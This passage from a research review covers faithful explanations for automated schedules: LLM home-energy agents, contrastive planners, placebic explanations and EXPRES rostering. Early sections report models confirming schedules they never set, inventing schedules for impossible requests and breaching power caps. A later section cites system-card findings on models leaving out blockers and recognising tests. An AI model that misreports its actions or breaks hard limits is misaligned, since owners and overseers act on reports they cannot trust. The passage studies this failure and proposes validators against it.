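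With function calling, four models scheduled every appliance in the three-appliance task, and Llama-3.3 succeeded in 97% of runs. Every model did worse with text-parsed commands, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst, succeeding in only half its runs. In 89% of its failed runs with a single appliance, Claude made no tool call but still wrote a fluent confirmation of a schedule. The message could include a time, a cost and a sensible reason for a schedule that had never been set, and an owner who read it would have expected the appliance to run.

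The number of these false confirmations is unclear, because Jonah and colleagues list the 50% success rate in their results for three appliances but describe the failures as concentrated in the single-appliance task.

### Thirteen conflicts

The experimenters then wrote 13 scenarios in which cheap operation, or the owner's own request, conflicts with a hard limit or something else goes wrong:

- **Deadlines (four scenarios).** The cheapest charging window for the car ends too late, and the cheapest valid one costs 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% more.
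- **Power cap (two).** The appliances' cheapest times overlap, but the household may use only 9 kilowatts for them at once.
- **Irregular calendars (three).** The agent has to work out the deadline from a night shift, from several possible events, or from the time an event ends.
- **Impossible requests (two).** No complete charge fits before the deadline.
- **Conflicting instruction (one).** The owner asks for overnight charging but has a 05:30 departure in the calendar.
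- **Tool failure (one).** The first request for prices returns an error, and the agent should try again instead of guessing.

Each model ran every scenario three times with a basic prompt and three times with a guided prompt, for a total of 78 runs per model. The guided prompt told the model to put hard limits before cost and to report impossible requests.

| Model | Success with function calling, ordinary days | Success with text-parsed commands, ordinary days | Correct behaviour in the 13 conflicts |
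|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 94% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97% | 81% | 50% |

The models score nearly the same on ordinary days with function calling but very differently in the conflicts. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because repeating a scenario three times with the same inputs adds little independent evidence. Claude and Gemini differ by only five runs.

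### A correct deadline and a late start

In one of the irregular calendars, the car had to be ready by 06:30, with no slack. Claude and Gemini both identified this deadline correctly in their text, but with either prompt they scheduled the start one half-hour slot too late.

The optimiser's rule for a valid start, counted in slots, is:

start + duration + buffer ≤ deadline

A six-hour charge takes 12 slots, and slot 13 begins at 06:30. Jonah and colleagues don't give the length of the buffer, the spare time between the end of charging and the deadline, so the table uses an assumed buffer of one 30-minute slot. That leaves exactly one valid start, which fits their description of the case as having zero slack.

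| Start | Slots used for charging | Finish | Start + 12 + 1 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 0 (00:00) | 0 to 11 | 06:00 | 13 | Yes |
| Slot 1 (00:30) | 1 to 12 | 06:30 | 14 | No |
| Slot 2 (01:00) | 2 to 13 | 07:00 | 15 | No |

On this assumption, the two models started the car at 00:30. Charging then takes up slot 12, from 06:00 to 06:30, which the rule reserves as the buffer. The sentence "your car must be ready by 06:30" is true, and the car would be ready by then, but only if charging didn't run slow. If there was no buffer, 00:30 was a valid start and the models chose 01:00. An owner who left at 06:30 would then have 40.7 of the 44.4 kilowatt-hours they needed. The sentence about the deadline would be the same in both cases, so the owner couldn't use it to judge how bad the error is. They could judge that from a finish time that software calculated from the committed action.

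The published rates imply that Claude, the model that respected limits best, failed only six of its 78 runs, all with irregular calendars. It faced this particular case six times, so all its failures seem to have been in this case, where it had described the limit correctly.

It is harder to tell whether the sentence was faithful. The models may have worked from the deadline but miscounted, for example by forgetting the buffer. They may also have chosen the start in some other way and mentioned the deadline because it was in the calendar. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but a slightly modified version could. If prices fell steadily through the night, the cheapest valid start would always be the last one. Moving the deadline from 06:30 to 07:30 should then move the start by two slots if the model was using the deadline. The models in this experiment stated the right rule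 but chose the wrong action, and other researchers have measured the same mismatch in poker-playing models.

### Schedules for impossible requests

A car that starts charging at midnight can't complete a six-hour charge by 05:00. When given a request like this, the agent should call the tool for reporting that no schedule is possible. The tool logs the refusal as an action, so nobody has to infer it from the wording of a message.

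Claude reported the problem in all 12 of its runs. Qwen-3 invented a schedule in seven of its 12 runs and Llama in six, while Claude and Gemini never did. An owner who is given an invented schedule loses the evening in which they could have changed their plans. If they had known that the charge needed six hours and only five were available, they could have accepted a partial charge or planned to leave later.

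The guided prompt told the models to report such requests, but it did not reliably make them do so. The rate of correct reports rose from 50% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 17% to 67% for Qwen-3, but fell from 100% to 83% for Gemini and from 50% to zero for Llama.

### Savings that come from breaking a limit

The car draws 7.4 kilowatts and has to charge alone, because running either of the other appliances at the same time would exceed the 9-kilowatt cap. GPT-4o-mini broke the cap in all 12 of its power-cap runs. It also followed the request for overnight charging in all six runs where the request conflicted with the early departure.

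These invalid schedules looked very cheap. Their average cost gap, the difference from the cost of the optimiser's schedule, was −152.9%. If the best valid schedule cost £1, a schedule with that gap would earn the household 53 pence, which is possible when the tariff pays people to use electricity. An agent could report such a figure accurately and truthfully explain that it had picked the cheapest hours, but the owner would still be comparing an unusable schedule with usable ones. An explanation should include a cost or saving only after the schedule has passed a check against the limits.

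Anyone testing only cost would have recommended GPT-4o-mini. With function calling, it matched the optimum in every ordinary run. Its schedules cost £24.63 over a simulated week, compared with £24.10 for an optimiser that used the actual data and £51.27 for a timer that started appliances at midnight. Jonah and colleagues chose it as the "champion" for further tests, using a rule that ranked models first by their results on ordinary days, then by deadlines and reports of impossible requests, and finally by running cost, without considering the power cap.

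### A validator that ignores the prose

Jonah and colleagues conclude that a deterministic validator should check every committed schedule before any device acts on it. It would check each appliance's duration, the deadline, the calendar, the end of the planning day, the power cap, and whether any appliance is missing or scheduled twice. It would not read the explanation. It would reject any schedule that failed or pass it to an optimiser for repair.

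Such a program would have caught all three kinds of failure. It would reject the 00:30 start because 14 is more than 13. It would find that the owner had asked for the dishwasher but that no command for it existed. It would reject every start the model tried for an impossible request. It could also guarantee that the report matches the action, if software fills in the report from the approved command.

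This is a recommendation, and the experimenters left the guarded system for future work. Their scheduling tool already "validates" a start slot before committing it, but it still accepted schedules that exceeded the power cap, so its checks can't have covered every limit.

A validator also needs the right limits, so its deadline has to come from the calendar or the owner rather than from the model. In the 06:30 case, Qwen-3 with the basic prompt started charging the car about ten hours late. Jonah and colleagues don't explain why, but misreading 06:30 as 16:30 would produce an error of that size. If that happened, a validator using the model's deadline would approve a 10:00 start, because charging would finish at 16:00.

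Even with the right limits, a validator can't check whether the agent's stated reason is the actual cause of its choice. If the agent had correctly started charging the car at midnight and written "I chose midnight because electricity is cheapest then", the validator would have approved the schedule, even though midnight was the only valid start time whatever the prices.

If an optimiser repairs the model's schedule by moving the start from 00:30 to 00:00, the model's original rationale is for a schedule that no longer exists. A faithful explanation would have to be based on the repair, in which the optimiser moved the start half an hour earlier to leave the required margin before 06:30.

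### Agents that audit their own reasoning

Another approach is to check the reasoning before the agent acts on it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, describe a method called SAVER, in which an agent works as follows:

1. It generates several lines of reasoning under different instructions, for example one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence.
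2. It selects a few that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share the same mistake.
3. It audits each step for six kinds of fault: missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisation.
4. It rewrites only the faulty steps, then audits again until it finds no more faults.
5. It picks one of the repaired lines of reasoning and acts on it.

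Yuan and colleagues call a step unfaithful if the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence don't support it well enough. Reasoning can pass this test without having caused the decision. They tested their method, SAVER, with small models on six question sets, most of which required short factual answers. On one set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 43.7% of questions exactly right with SAVER, 38.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% with a method based on debate. The gain over debate is small, and none of the tests involved committing a schedule.

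An audit could help catch the late start if the model wrote out its arithmetic, because an auditor could see that "12 slots plus a buffer fit between 00:30 and 06:30" is false. It would not help if the written reasoning was sound and the error first appeared in the command. Yuan and colleagues' method assumes that an agent's reasoning determines what it does next, although they also cite evidence that agents' plans and stated reasons may not determine outcomes. Claude and Gemini gave the correct deadline but a start time that was too late, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption. A household agent could use both an audit and a validator, but the validator has to run last because only the command reaches the car.

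### Obstacles missing from the report

The models in the household tests are no longer the strongest available, but newer ones also give incomplete accounts of their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

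In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its reports in ordinary use could be less complete than its test results suggest.

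If a home energy agent can't get tonight's prices, it might reuse yesterday's and tell the owner that 02:30 is the cheapest time. Jonah and colleagues' tool-failure scenario tested whether the agent recovered from a failed price request. Qwen-3 and Llama recovered every time with the basic prompt but in only a third of runs with the guided one, so added instructions may not help every model as they helped OpenAI's. A validator that checks only whether a schedule meets its limits could approve one based on old prices. But the failed request is in the log, so ordinary software can add "tonight's prices were unavailable" to the owner's message whether or not the model mentions it.

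## Explaining a household schedule by what the alternative would cost

If an owner asks why the dishwasher will run at 02:00 instead of after dinner, a program can find the cheapest schedule that includes an after-dinner wash and report how much more it would cost. Cuttlefish, a home energy planner from the University of Bristol, does this without a language model. Ordinary software computes both schedules and puts the cost difference into a fixed sentence. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) describes the planner and reports a controlled study of its explanations.

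Cuttlefish plans a week for a washing machine, a dryer, a dishwasher, an electric car and a battery. The owner states requirements, such as one dishwasher run by Thursday and another afterwards, and the planner looks for the cheapest schedule that meets all of them. The prices come from Octopus Agile, the half-hourly British tariff. For each hour, the planner works out the household's net use:

net use = energy for appliances + energy into the battery − energy out of the battery

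If the result is positive, the household buys that amount at the import price. If it is negative, the household sells the surplus at the export price, which is usually lower. Unlike the Austrian system, Cuttlefish has to schedule everything together, because a dishwasher that runs while the battery is discharging uses power the household could have sold.

### From a question to a second schedule

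Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They first showed 15 people some computer-generated plans and collected 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the total asked for a comparison, for example with a plan that left out an action or did it at another time. The method answers such questions in six steps:

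1. The program takes the original problem, its plan and the owner's question, such as "why doesn't the dishwasher run during the day?"
2. It turns the question into a constraint (at least one run between 07:00 and 23:00) and adds it to the problem. All the original constraints still apply.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The program checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
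5. The owner sees both plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.
6. The owner can stop there or ask another question about either plan.

Here is an example with invented prices. A household needs one dishwasher run, at any time of day, which takes an hour and uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The battery starts empty, holds 1 kWh, and takes an hour to charge or discharge. To keep the sums short, the planner can use only three hours:

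| Hour | Price to buy 1 kWh | Payment for selling 1 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 8p | 5p |
| 13:00 | 12p | 6p |
| 19:00 | 30p | 15p |

The planner recommends running the dishwasher and charging the battery at 02:00, then selling the battery's energy at 19:00. The owner asks why the dishwasher doesn't run during the day. After seeing the answer, the owner asks about a run after 18:00, and the planner solves the problem again each time:

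| Schedule | 02:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Buy 2.2 kWh: 17.6p | Nothing | Sell 1 kWh: −15p | 2.6p |
| Dishwasher between 07:00 and 23:00 | Buy 1 kWh: 8p | Buy 1.2 kWh: 14.4p | Sell 1 kWh: −15p | 7.4p |
| Dishwasher after 18:00 | Buy 1 kWh: 8p | Nothing | Buy 0.2 kWh: 6p | 14.0p |

A daytime run adds 4.8p to the bill and an evening run adds 11.4p. The owner could not have worked out the evening figure from the prices alone. Electricity costs 22p more per kWh at 19:00 than at 02:00, so the wash would seem to cost 26.4p more. The actual increase is less than half of that because the battery would supply most of the wash, using energy that would otherwise be sold for 15p. At 11.4p, the owner might well prefer the evening and adopt the second schedule.

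Each new question can build on the last, so an owner can work towards an acceptable plan without stating every preference in advance. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to problems in which quantities change continuously, and also lets users build each question on earlier ones.

### What makes the answer faithful

Adding a constraint can only reduce the number of permitted schedules. The cheapest schedule that remains can't cost less than the cheapest one overall, so:

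cost of the best schedule with the owner's suggestion − cost of the best schedule overall ≥ 0

The planner's only objective is to minimise cost, so this difference is why it didn't choose the evening wash. A language model could write "an evening wash costs 11.4p more" without calculating anything, but Cuttlefish can only produce the figure by solving both problems.

The answer is faithful to the planner's objective by construction, but it doesn't describe the planner's search. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about how the planner found its plan. Cost also can't explain a choice between two schedules that cost the same. That choice depended on something else, such as the order in which the planner examined the schedules, and the user should be told that price wasn't the reason.

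The guarantee also depends on the planner finding the best schedule both times. The reported difference will be too small, and may even be negative, if the recommended schedule isn't the best one, and too large if the alternative isn't the best of its kind. Krarup and colleagues tested this on 840 problems with randomly generated questions, usually giving the planner three minutes. It found no plan for 86 of them. On the harder problems, many of the added constraints led to better plans than the original, and one question cut a plan's duration from about 256 time units to 171. They see this as an advantage of letting people challenge a plan, but it also means that "no quicker plan exists" would have been a false reason for choosing the original.

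Cuttlefish stops after three minutes or eight million states, where each state is a combination of battery charge and progress on the appliances' tasks. It then reports that it has exceeded its limit and prompts the owner to adjust the question. The message is accurate but doesn't answer the owner's question about the dishwasher.

A schedule that is optimal in the program's model can still be wrong for the household if the model is wrong. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues worked in whole hours and used only the first half-hourly price in each. If electricity cost 20p at 19:00 and 34p at 19:30, Cuttlefish would price the wash at 24p when it really cost 32.4p. The model also assumes that the battery loses no energy and sets no limit on the household's total power. Several participants noticed that it leaves out the rule that the dryer has to run after the washing machine. If the dryer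 started before the wash had finished, the schedule would be useless, even though "it is cheapest then" would faithfully explain why the program chose it.

Some questions don't fit the method. Cuttlefish treats every question as a new requirement for a minimum number of runs in a given period. Suppose the owner in the example had originally asked for an overnight wash. Asking about 19:00 would then add a second wash instead of moving the first. The two washes would cost 23.6p in total, so Cuttlefish would report an increase of 21p, although moving the wash would add only 11.4p. Participants complained about unwanted extra runs of this kind.

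The method only adds constraints, so the program can't drop the overnight requirement to calculate the cost of moving the wash. For the same reason, it can't calculate how much a deadline costs an owner, which would require removing the deadline and solving again. Staff rostering systems also draw their reasons from constraints. Cuttlefish doesn't accept direct questions about the battery either. One participant wanted to know why it had scheduled appliances on two consecutive days. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, noted that comparisons may not suit every question about a plan.

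### The controlled study

Liu and colleagues recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to two groups. After exclusions, 63 people had access to questions and explanations and 65 did not. Everyone saw recommended schedules for two fictional people. Alice works from 09:00 to 17:00 and spends two days a week at home. Bob works nights and can do laundry only between 07:00 and 15:00. Participants then rated the schedules on a scale from 1 to 7:

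| Rating | Story | With explanations | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | .033 |
| Satisfaction | Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | .01 |
| Helpfulness | Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | .029 |
| Helpfulness | Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | .076 |
| Ease of understanding | Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | .055 |
| Ease of understanding | Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | .169 |

Satisfaction was significantly higher with explanations in both stories, and helpfulness was significantly higher in Alice's. Liu and colleagues write that understanding tended to improve, but the difference was not significant in either story.

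Even the significant results are fairly weak. Liu and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect differences only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values and leave only the satisfaction result for Bob below .05. With six comparisons, a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings, would lower the threshold to .0083, and none of the p-values is below that.

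The two groups differed in more than the explanations. People in the explanation group had to ask at least five different questions about each story, and the planner took an average of 117.5 seconds to compute each answer. They spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 minutes for the others. The waiting may have lowered their ratings, since it was their most common complaint about the interface, but the extra time with the schedules may have raised them. Asking questions may itself have affected their ratings, since *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that the interactivity of explanations affected how much trust people reported.

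A third problem is that nobody tested what participants had understood. They rated whether they found the schedule easy to understand, and people can be wrong about that. One possible test would have been to show them new prices and ask when the dishwasher would run, or which of two changes would cost more.

The written comments give slightly better evidence of understanding. In the group without explanations, participants questioned the timing of individual tasks six times for Alice and 13 times for Bob. Some wrongly believed that a cheaper schedule existed, which Cuttlefish's answers could correct. The group with explanations commented on timing six times for Alice and three times for Bob, mostly about the order of the washer and dryer. However, these counts are small, and participants chose whether to comment.

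Krarup and colleagues' own user study had a better control group. All 20 participants could ask questions about a warehouse robot plan and see the alternative plan, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. Their median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. This suggests that a clear comparison increases satisfaction beyond what the chance to ask questions provides, but the groups were small and the study again measured satisfaction.

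### What people want from a smart home

Comparisons don't suit every situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six confusing scenes in automated homes and offices. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one (what would have had to be different) and no explanation. For a locked meeting room door, for example, the causal explanation was "it is before 8:30 a.m.", and the counterfactual one was that the door would be open if it were later.

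Neither kind of explanation was better overall. People found the causal explanations much easier to read, rating their language 4.24 out of 5 compared with 2.94 for the counterfactuals, and preferred them under time pressure. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change the system's behavior, especially if the explanation named something they could act on. An owner who hears the dishwasher at night may therefore want only "electricity is cheapest now", but will need to know what running it at another time would cost to decide whether to move the wash.

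Trapp and colleagues told participants in advance that every explanation was correct. This was sensible for a study of preferences, but the rankings therefore can't show whether people would notice a false explanation. One of the causal explanations also contained almost no information: "The speaker remains off because no rule was executed."

*V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser-based simulation for studying people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Participants walk through a virtual home, operate its devices and receive explanations while the software records what they do. If a heater won't turn off, researchers can see whether the explanation leads someone to close the window that is letting in cold air. Sadeghi and colleagues have used the simulation with 159 participants but have not yet published the effects of the explanations.

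### Reasons with nothing in them

An empty reason can be enough to get people to agree to a request. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request.

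Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a simulated nutrition app. "Placebic" explanations, named after placebos, look like reasons but contain no information. One example was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. There were ten people in each group:

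| Outcome | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood the processing | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty reasons made people feel they understood about as often as the real ones did, and some people acted on the empty ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the understanding ratings in the Cuttlefish study. The groups were tiny and all the participants had a background in IT, so the exact numbers mean little.

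Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, one group read a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Another group read a useful explanation, such as that the person will live a long time and so should file later to get higher monthly payments, and a third read no explanation. In a later test without help, people's answers were off by an average of 3.05 years after placebic explanations, 2.52 after useful ones and 2.87 after none. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the software, although only the useful explanations had helped.

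The sample reason in the Austrian agent's prompt, "Optimal cost window", is placebic in this sense, because an owner who already knows that the agent looks for low prices learns nothing from it. Cuttlefish's answer does inform the owner, who can't know the 11.4p in advance.

Placebic explanations don't always work. Shymanski and colleagues found that people who received them were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received none. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found no condition in which explanations raised the trust people reported. Bad explanations can also discourage people from following an AI's predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but unfaithful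 explanation than when it came with none.

### Why approval can't show faithfulness

These mixed results don't make user ratings a good test of faithfulness, because users see the stated reason but not how the agent chose. The direct evidence fits this argument. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people rated explanations of a model's predictions from photographs of faces, giving good explanations 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71.

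Explanations can also mislead experts. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes explanations designed to make an untrustworthy model look acceptable. Domain experts who saw them trusted the model, and their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

Palod and colleagues' own experiment shows what a comparison can add when people can't check an answer themselves. They gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The published accuracy rates imply these levels of acceptance:

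| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

An argument in favour of an answer made people accept more correct answers and, to a lesser extent, more wrong ones. Only showing arguments both for and against made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group had just 25 people, and arguments about a physics answer are quite different from the costs of two schedules. Still, the result supports showing an owner the best alternative along with the reason for the recommendation.

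The Cuttlefish study could have included another group to test whether the ratings depended on faithfulness. These participants would ask the same questions and wait just as long, but the program would replace each cost difference with an invented figure of a similar size. If they were as satisfied as the participants who saw the real figures, the higher ratings would not be evidence that the figures were right. The experimenters could check the real figures without participants by solving both problems again with a different planner.

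## Explaining staff rosters from the constraints that produced them

When a rostering program rejects a request for a desk on Thursday, it is usually because colleagues have the desks, so an explanation has to draw on what those colleagues asked for. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022) describe EXPRES, a system that generates such explanations. They built it at the bank J.P. Morgan, where a scheduling tool allocated a limited number of desks as staff returned to the office during the COVID-19 pandemic.

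The scheduling tool keeps to fixed limits, such as the number of desks and the most days each person wants to come in. Within those limits it considers four kinds of request, which the bank ranked:

1. a minimum number of days in the office each week
2. a desk on the day of an important meeting
3. a desk on the same day as a colleague in the same working group
4. a desk on a preferred weekday

The tool finds the schedules that satisfy the most rank-1 requests. Among those, it keeps the ones that satisfy the most rank-2 requests, and so on. A single request about a meeting therefore takes priority over any number of requests for preferred weekdays.

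### How EXPRES selects its reasons

EXPRES starts from the finished schedule and one refused request. For each desk in use that day, it looks for a granted request that could explain who has it. The request must be that person's own, concern that day's desk, and rank at least as high as the refused one. Pozanco and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if every reason passes these tests, and "complete" if it gives a reason for every desk.

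Several granted requests may qualify as the reason for the same desk, so a MILP optimiser chooses between them. It assigns each desk exactly one reason and minimises the sum of rank(p) × x(p, d) over all granted requests p and desks d, where x(p, d) is 1 if request p is the reason given for desk d, and 0 otherwise. Rank 1 is the most important, so the lowest total comes from using the most important requests.

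Here is an invented example with two desks and three employees. Ana prefers to come in on Thursdays. Ben has a meeting on Thursday. Ben and Cleo are in the same working group, and each has asked to be in with the other that day. Cleo also prefers Thursdays. The tool gives the desks to Ben and Cleo and refuses Ana's request. Each desk has two possible reasons, which makes four possible explanations:

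| Reason for Ben's desk | Reason for Cleo's desk | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting (2) | Working group (3) | 5 |
| Working group (3) | Working group (3) | 6 |
| Meeting (2) | Preferred day (4) | 6 |
| Working group (3) | Preferred day (4) | 7 |

The optimiser picks the first. A parser then puts the reasons into fixed sentence templates, groups those of the same kind and removes the names if necessary. Ana would read that both desks went to people with more important preferences, one because of a meeting and one because of a working group.

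### Choosing between true reasons

All four explanations are sound by EXPRES's tests, and every request in them is real. But they would leave Ana with different ideas of what happened. Deleting a request and building the schedule again shows which ones mattered:

| Deleted request | Who gets the desks |
|---|---|
| Ben's meeting | Ben and Cleo |
| Cleo's preferred day | Ben and Cleo |
| Both working-group requests | Ben, and either Ana or Cleo |

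Ana lost because of the working group. The explanation with the lowest total also includes Ben's meeting, although Ana would have lost without it. The explanation that pairs the meeting with Cleo's preferred day is worse, because it omits the working group and suggests that Ana lost a tie. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that a reason of equal rank suggests another optimal schedule in which the employee gets the desk, but no such schedule exists in this example. An explanation can therefore be "sound" without being faithful, because EXPRES checks that a granted request ranks high enough but not that it affected the outcome.

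The number of possible explanations grows quickly with the number of desks. In simulations with ten employees and five desks, each refusal of a preferred day had an average of 44.5 sound explanations. Two explanations of the same refusal differed, on average, in 2.3 of their five reasons. A person or a rule must therefore choose which explanation to give, and this is an editorial decision even when all the reasons are true.

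Pozanco and colleagues suggest that a system might pass over the explanation with the lowest total because a coworker's meeting is confidential, or because the employee may find working groups a more convincing reason. Confidentiality protects someone, but choosing a reason because it convinces is riskier, since an employer could use it to reduce complaints without explaining the decision any better. In Ana's case, hiding the meeting would do no harm, because the working group explains both desks.

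*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that chooses its reasons differently. It suggests changes to single shifts on a hospital ward and scores each plan with penalties for wrong staffing levels and broken rules. Its short reason for a change names only the penalty that falls most. If a change cut the overstaffing penalty by 5 and the penalty for too many consecutive working days by 4, the planner would read only about overstaffing. The reason would be accurate but leave out almost half the benefit.

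### Speed and employees' preferences

Pozanco and colleagues tested EXPRES on 1,200 refused requests in simulated teams of 10, 30 and 50 people. Even in the largest teams, it found the explanation with the lowest total in under half a second on average. In the teams of ten, however, it could not explain about 35% of refused minimum-days requests, the refusals employees might most want explained. It needs granted requests of equal or higher rank, and there weren't enough of them.

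The first user study compared this speed with people's. Ten managers and assistants who had used the scheduling tool saw a whole team's requests and schedule. The researchers asked them, "Why wasn't Edith assigned to the office on Thursday 18th November, as she requested?", and then a similar question about Ivan, who worked in a larger team. They took just over three minutes per answer on average. The simulated teams of 50 had about 280 refused requests a week, so at that pace a manager would need about 14 hours to explain them all. None of the managers' answers was sound or complete by EXPRES's definitions.

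In the second study, 28 employees imagined that they were Edith and then Ivan. For each, they read three EXPRES explanations and three of the managers' in random order, selected "the 3 explanations that satisfy you most", and ranked them. The numbers who selected each explanation were:

| Explanation | Edith | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| EXPRES, lowest total | 22 | 23 |
| EXPRES, alternative A | 19 | 17 |
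| EXPRES, alternative B | 14 | 11 |
| Manager, "too many people asked for that day" | 17 | 14 |
| Manager, the employee's own requests and limits | 5 | No such answer |
| Manager, partial account of colleagues' reasons | 7 | 8 and 11 (two answers) |

Employees clearly preferred the EXPRES explanations as a group, although for Edith they preferred a manager's vague sentence to one of them. This is evidence that people like specific reasons that follow the stated ranking, but not that they can recognise the right reason, because they saw only Edith's or Ivan's own requests and schedule and couldn't check claims about colleagues. Style may also have affected their preference, since the managers typed their answers into a chat, with slips and guesses such as "perhaps", while the EXPRES sentences were tidy and uniform.

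Only five people chose the answer that mentioned that Edith had set a maximum of two days a week, a relevant fact that all three EXPRES explanations lacked. The tool had already given her Wednesday and Friday, so she could have had Thursday only by giving up one of them. The answer also included a confused remark about dates she hadn't requested.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations made people happier with their schedules, which the Cuttlefish study didn't do. The participants were 207 computer science students. As in Cuttlefish, the explanations showed what others would lose if the request were granted. A control group read an empty reason instead, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". When the problem was sharing out tasks, satisfaction with an unfavourable result averaged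 1.63 out of 5 after the empty reason and 2.70 after a statement of the total loss. The desire to complain was also lower after the statement of loss, at 2.67 compared with 4.00. Real information did more than a placebo, but, as in the Cuttlefish study, nobody received a false figure for comparison.

### When a reason reveals a colleague's request

Removing names protects people poorly in a small team. Ana can see who has the desks on Thursday, so a reason that mentions "one employee" with a meeting leaves her two people to guess from. Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh (2023), in *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, propose measuring what an explanation gives away:

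privacy loss = constraints in the explanation − constraints the reader may see

Where several explanations exist, their system aims to give the one with the lowest loss. In their example, an employee called Thanos wants only morning or afternoon shifts. On Tuesday, Rose has the morning and Vicky has the afternoon, and both have higher priority. Thanos may see the company's rules and Rose's requests, but not Vicky's. The last row of this table adds an answer that covers both shifts:

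| Explanation | Constraints | Visible to Thanos | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose has the morning, and only one person can work it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Vicky has the afternoon, and only one person can work it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of these | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The system would choose the explanation about Rose. But Thanos would have accepted either shift, so he could reasonably ask about the afternoon, and a full answer would give up one unit of privacy. The measure is also crude, because it counts a colleague's medical appointment the same as a preference for Tuesdays.

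If Thanos isn't allowed to see anyone's requests, Vasileiou and colleagues suggest removing Rose from the explanation and giving only the general rule of one person per shift. That rule would be equally true if Thanos had the shift instead of Rose, so it can't explain why he didn't get it. It also doesn't meet their own definition of an explanation, which requires the outcome to follow logically from the reasons given. "A colleague with higher priority has the shift" would give more of the cause without naming anyone.

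Their user study suggests that people accept this trade-off but aren't very satisfied with it. Sixty participants learned that an automated scheduler hadn't met their request. They then chose either an explanation that included a colleague's name and private constraint or one that included only a public rule. About 83% chose the public rule, but only 54% of those people were satisfied with it, or roughly 27 of the 60.

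Vasileiou and colleagues also distinguish "why" questions from "what to change" questions. A "why" answer is a smallest set of constraints from which the refusal follows. For Ana, that set is the two-desk limit and the rule that puts Ben and Cleo's working group ahead of a preferred day. A "what to change" answer is a smallest set of constraints whose removal would make the request possible. Removing the desk limit would be enough, so a manager could solve the problem by adding a third desk. If Ben and Cleo worked together on another day, Ana would only tie with Cleo. Ana can't make either change herself, so the answer is more useful to her manager. EXPRES handles only "why" questions.

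### Schedules as arguments

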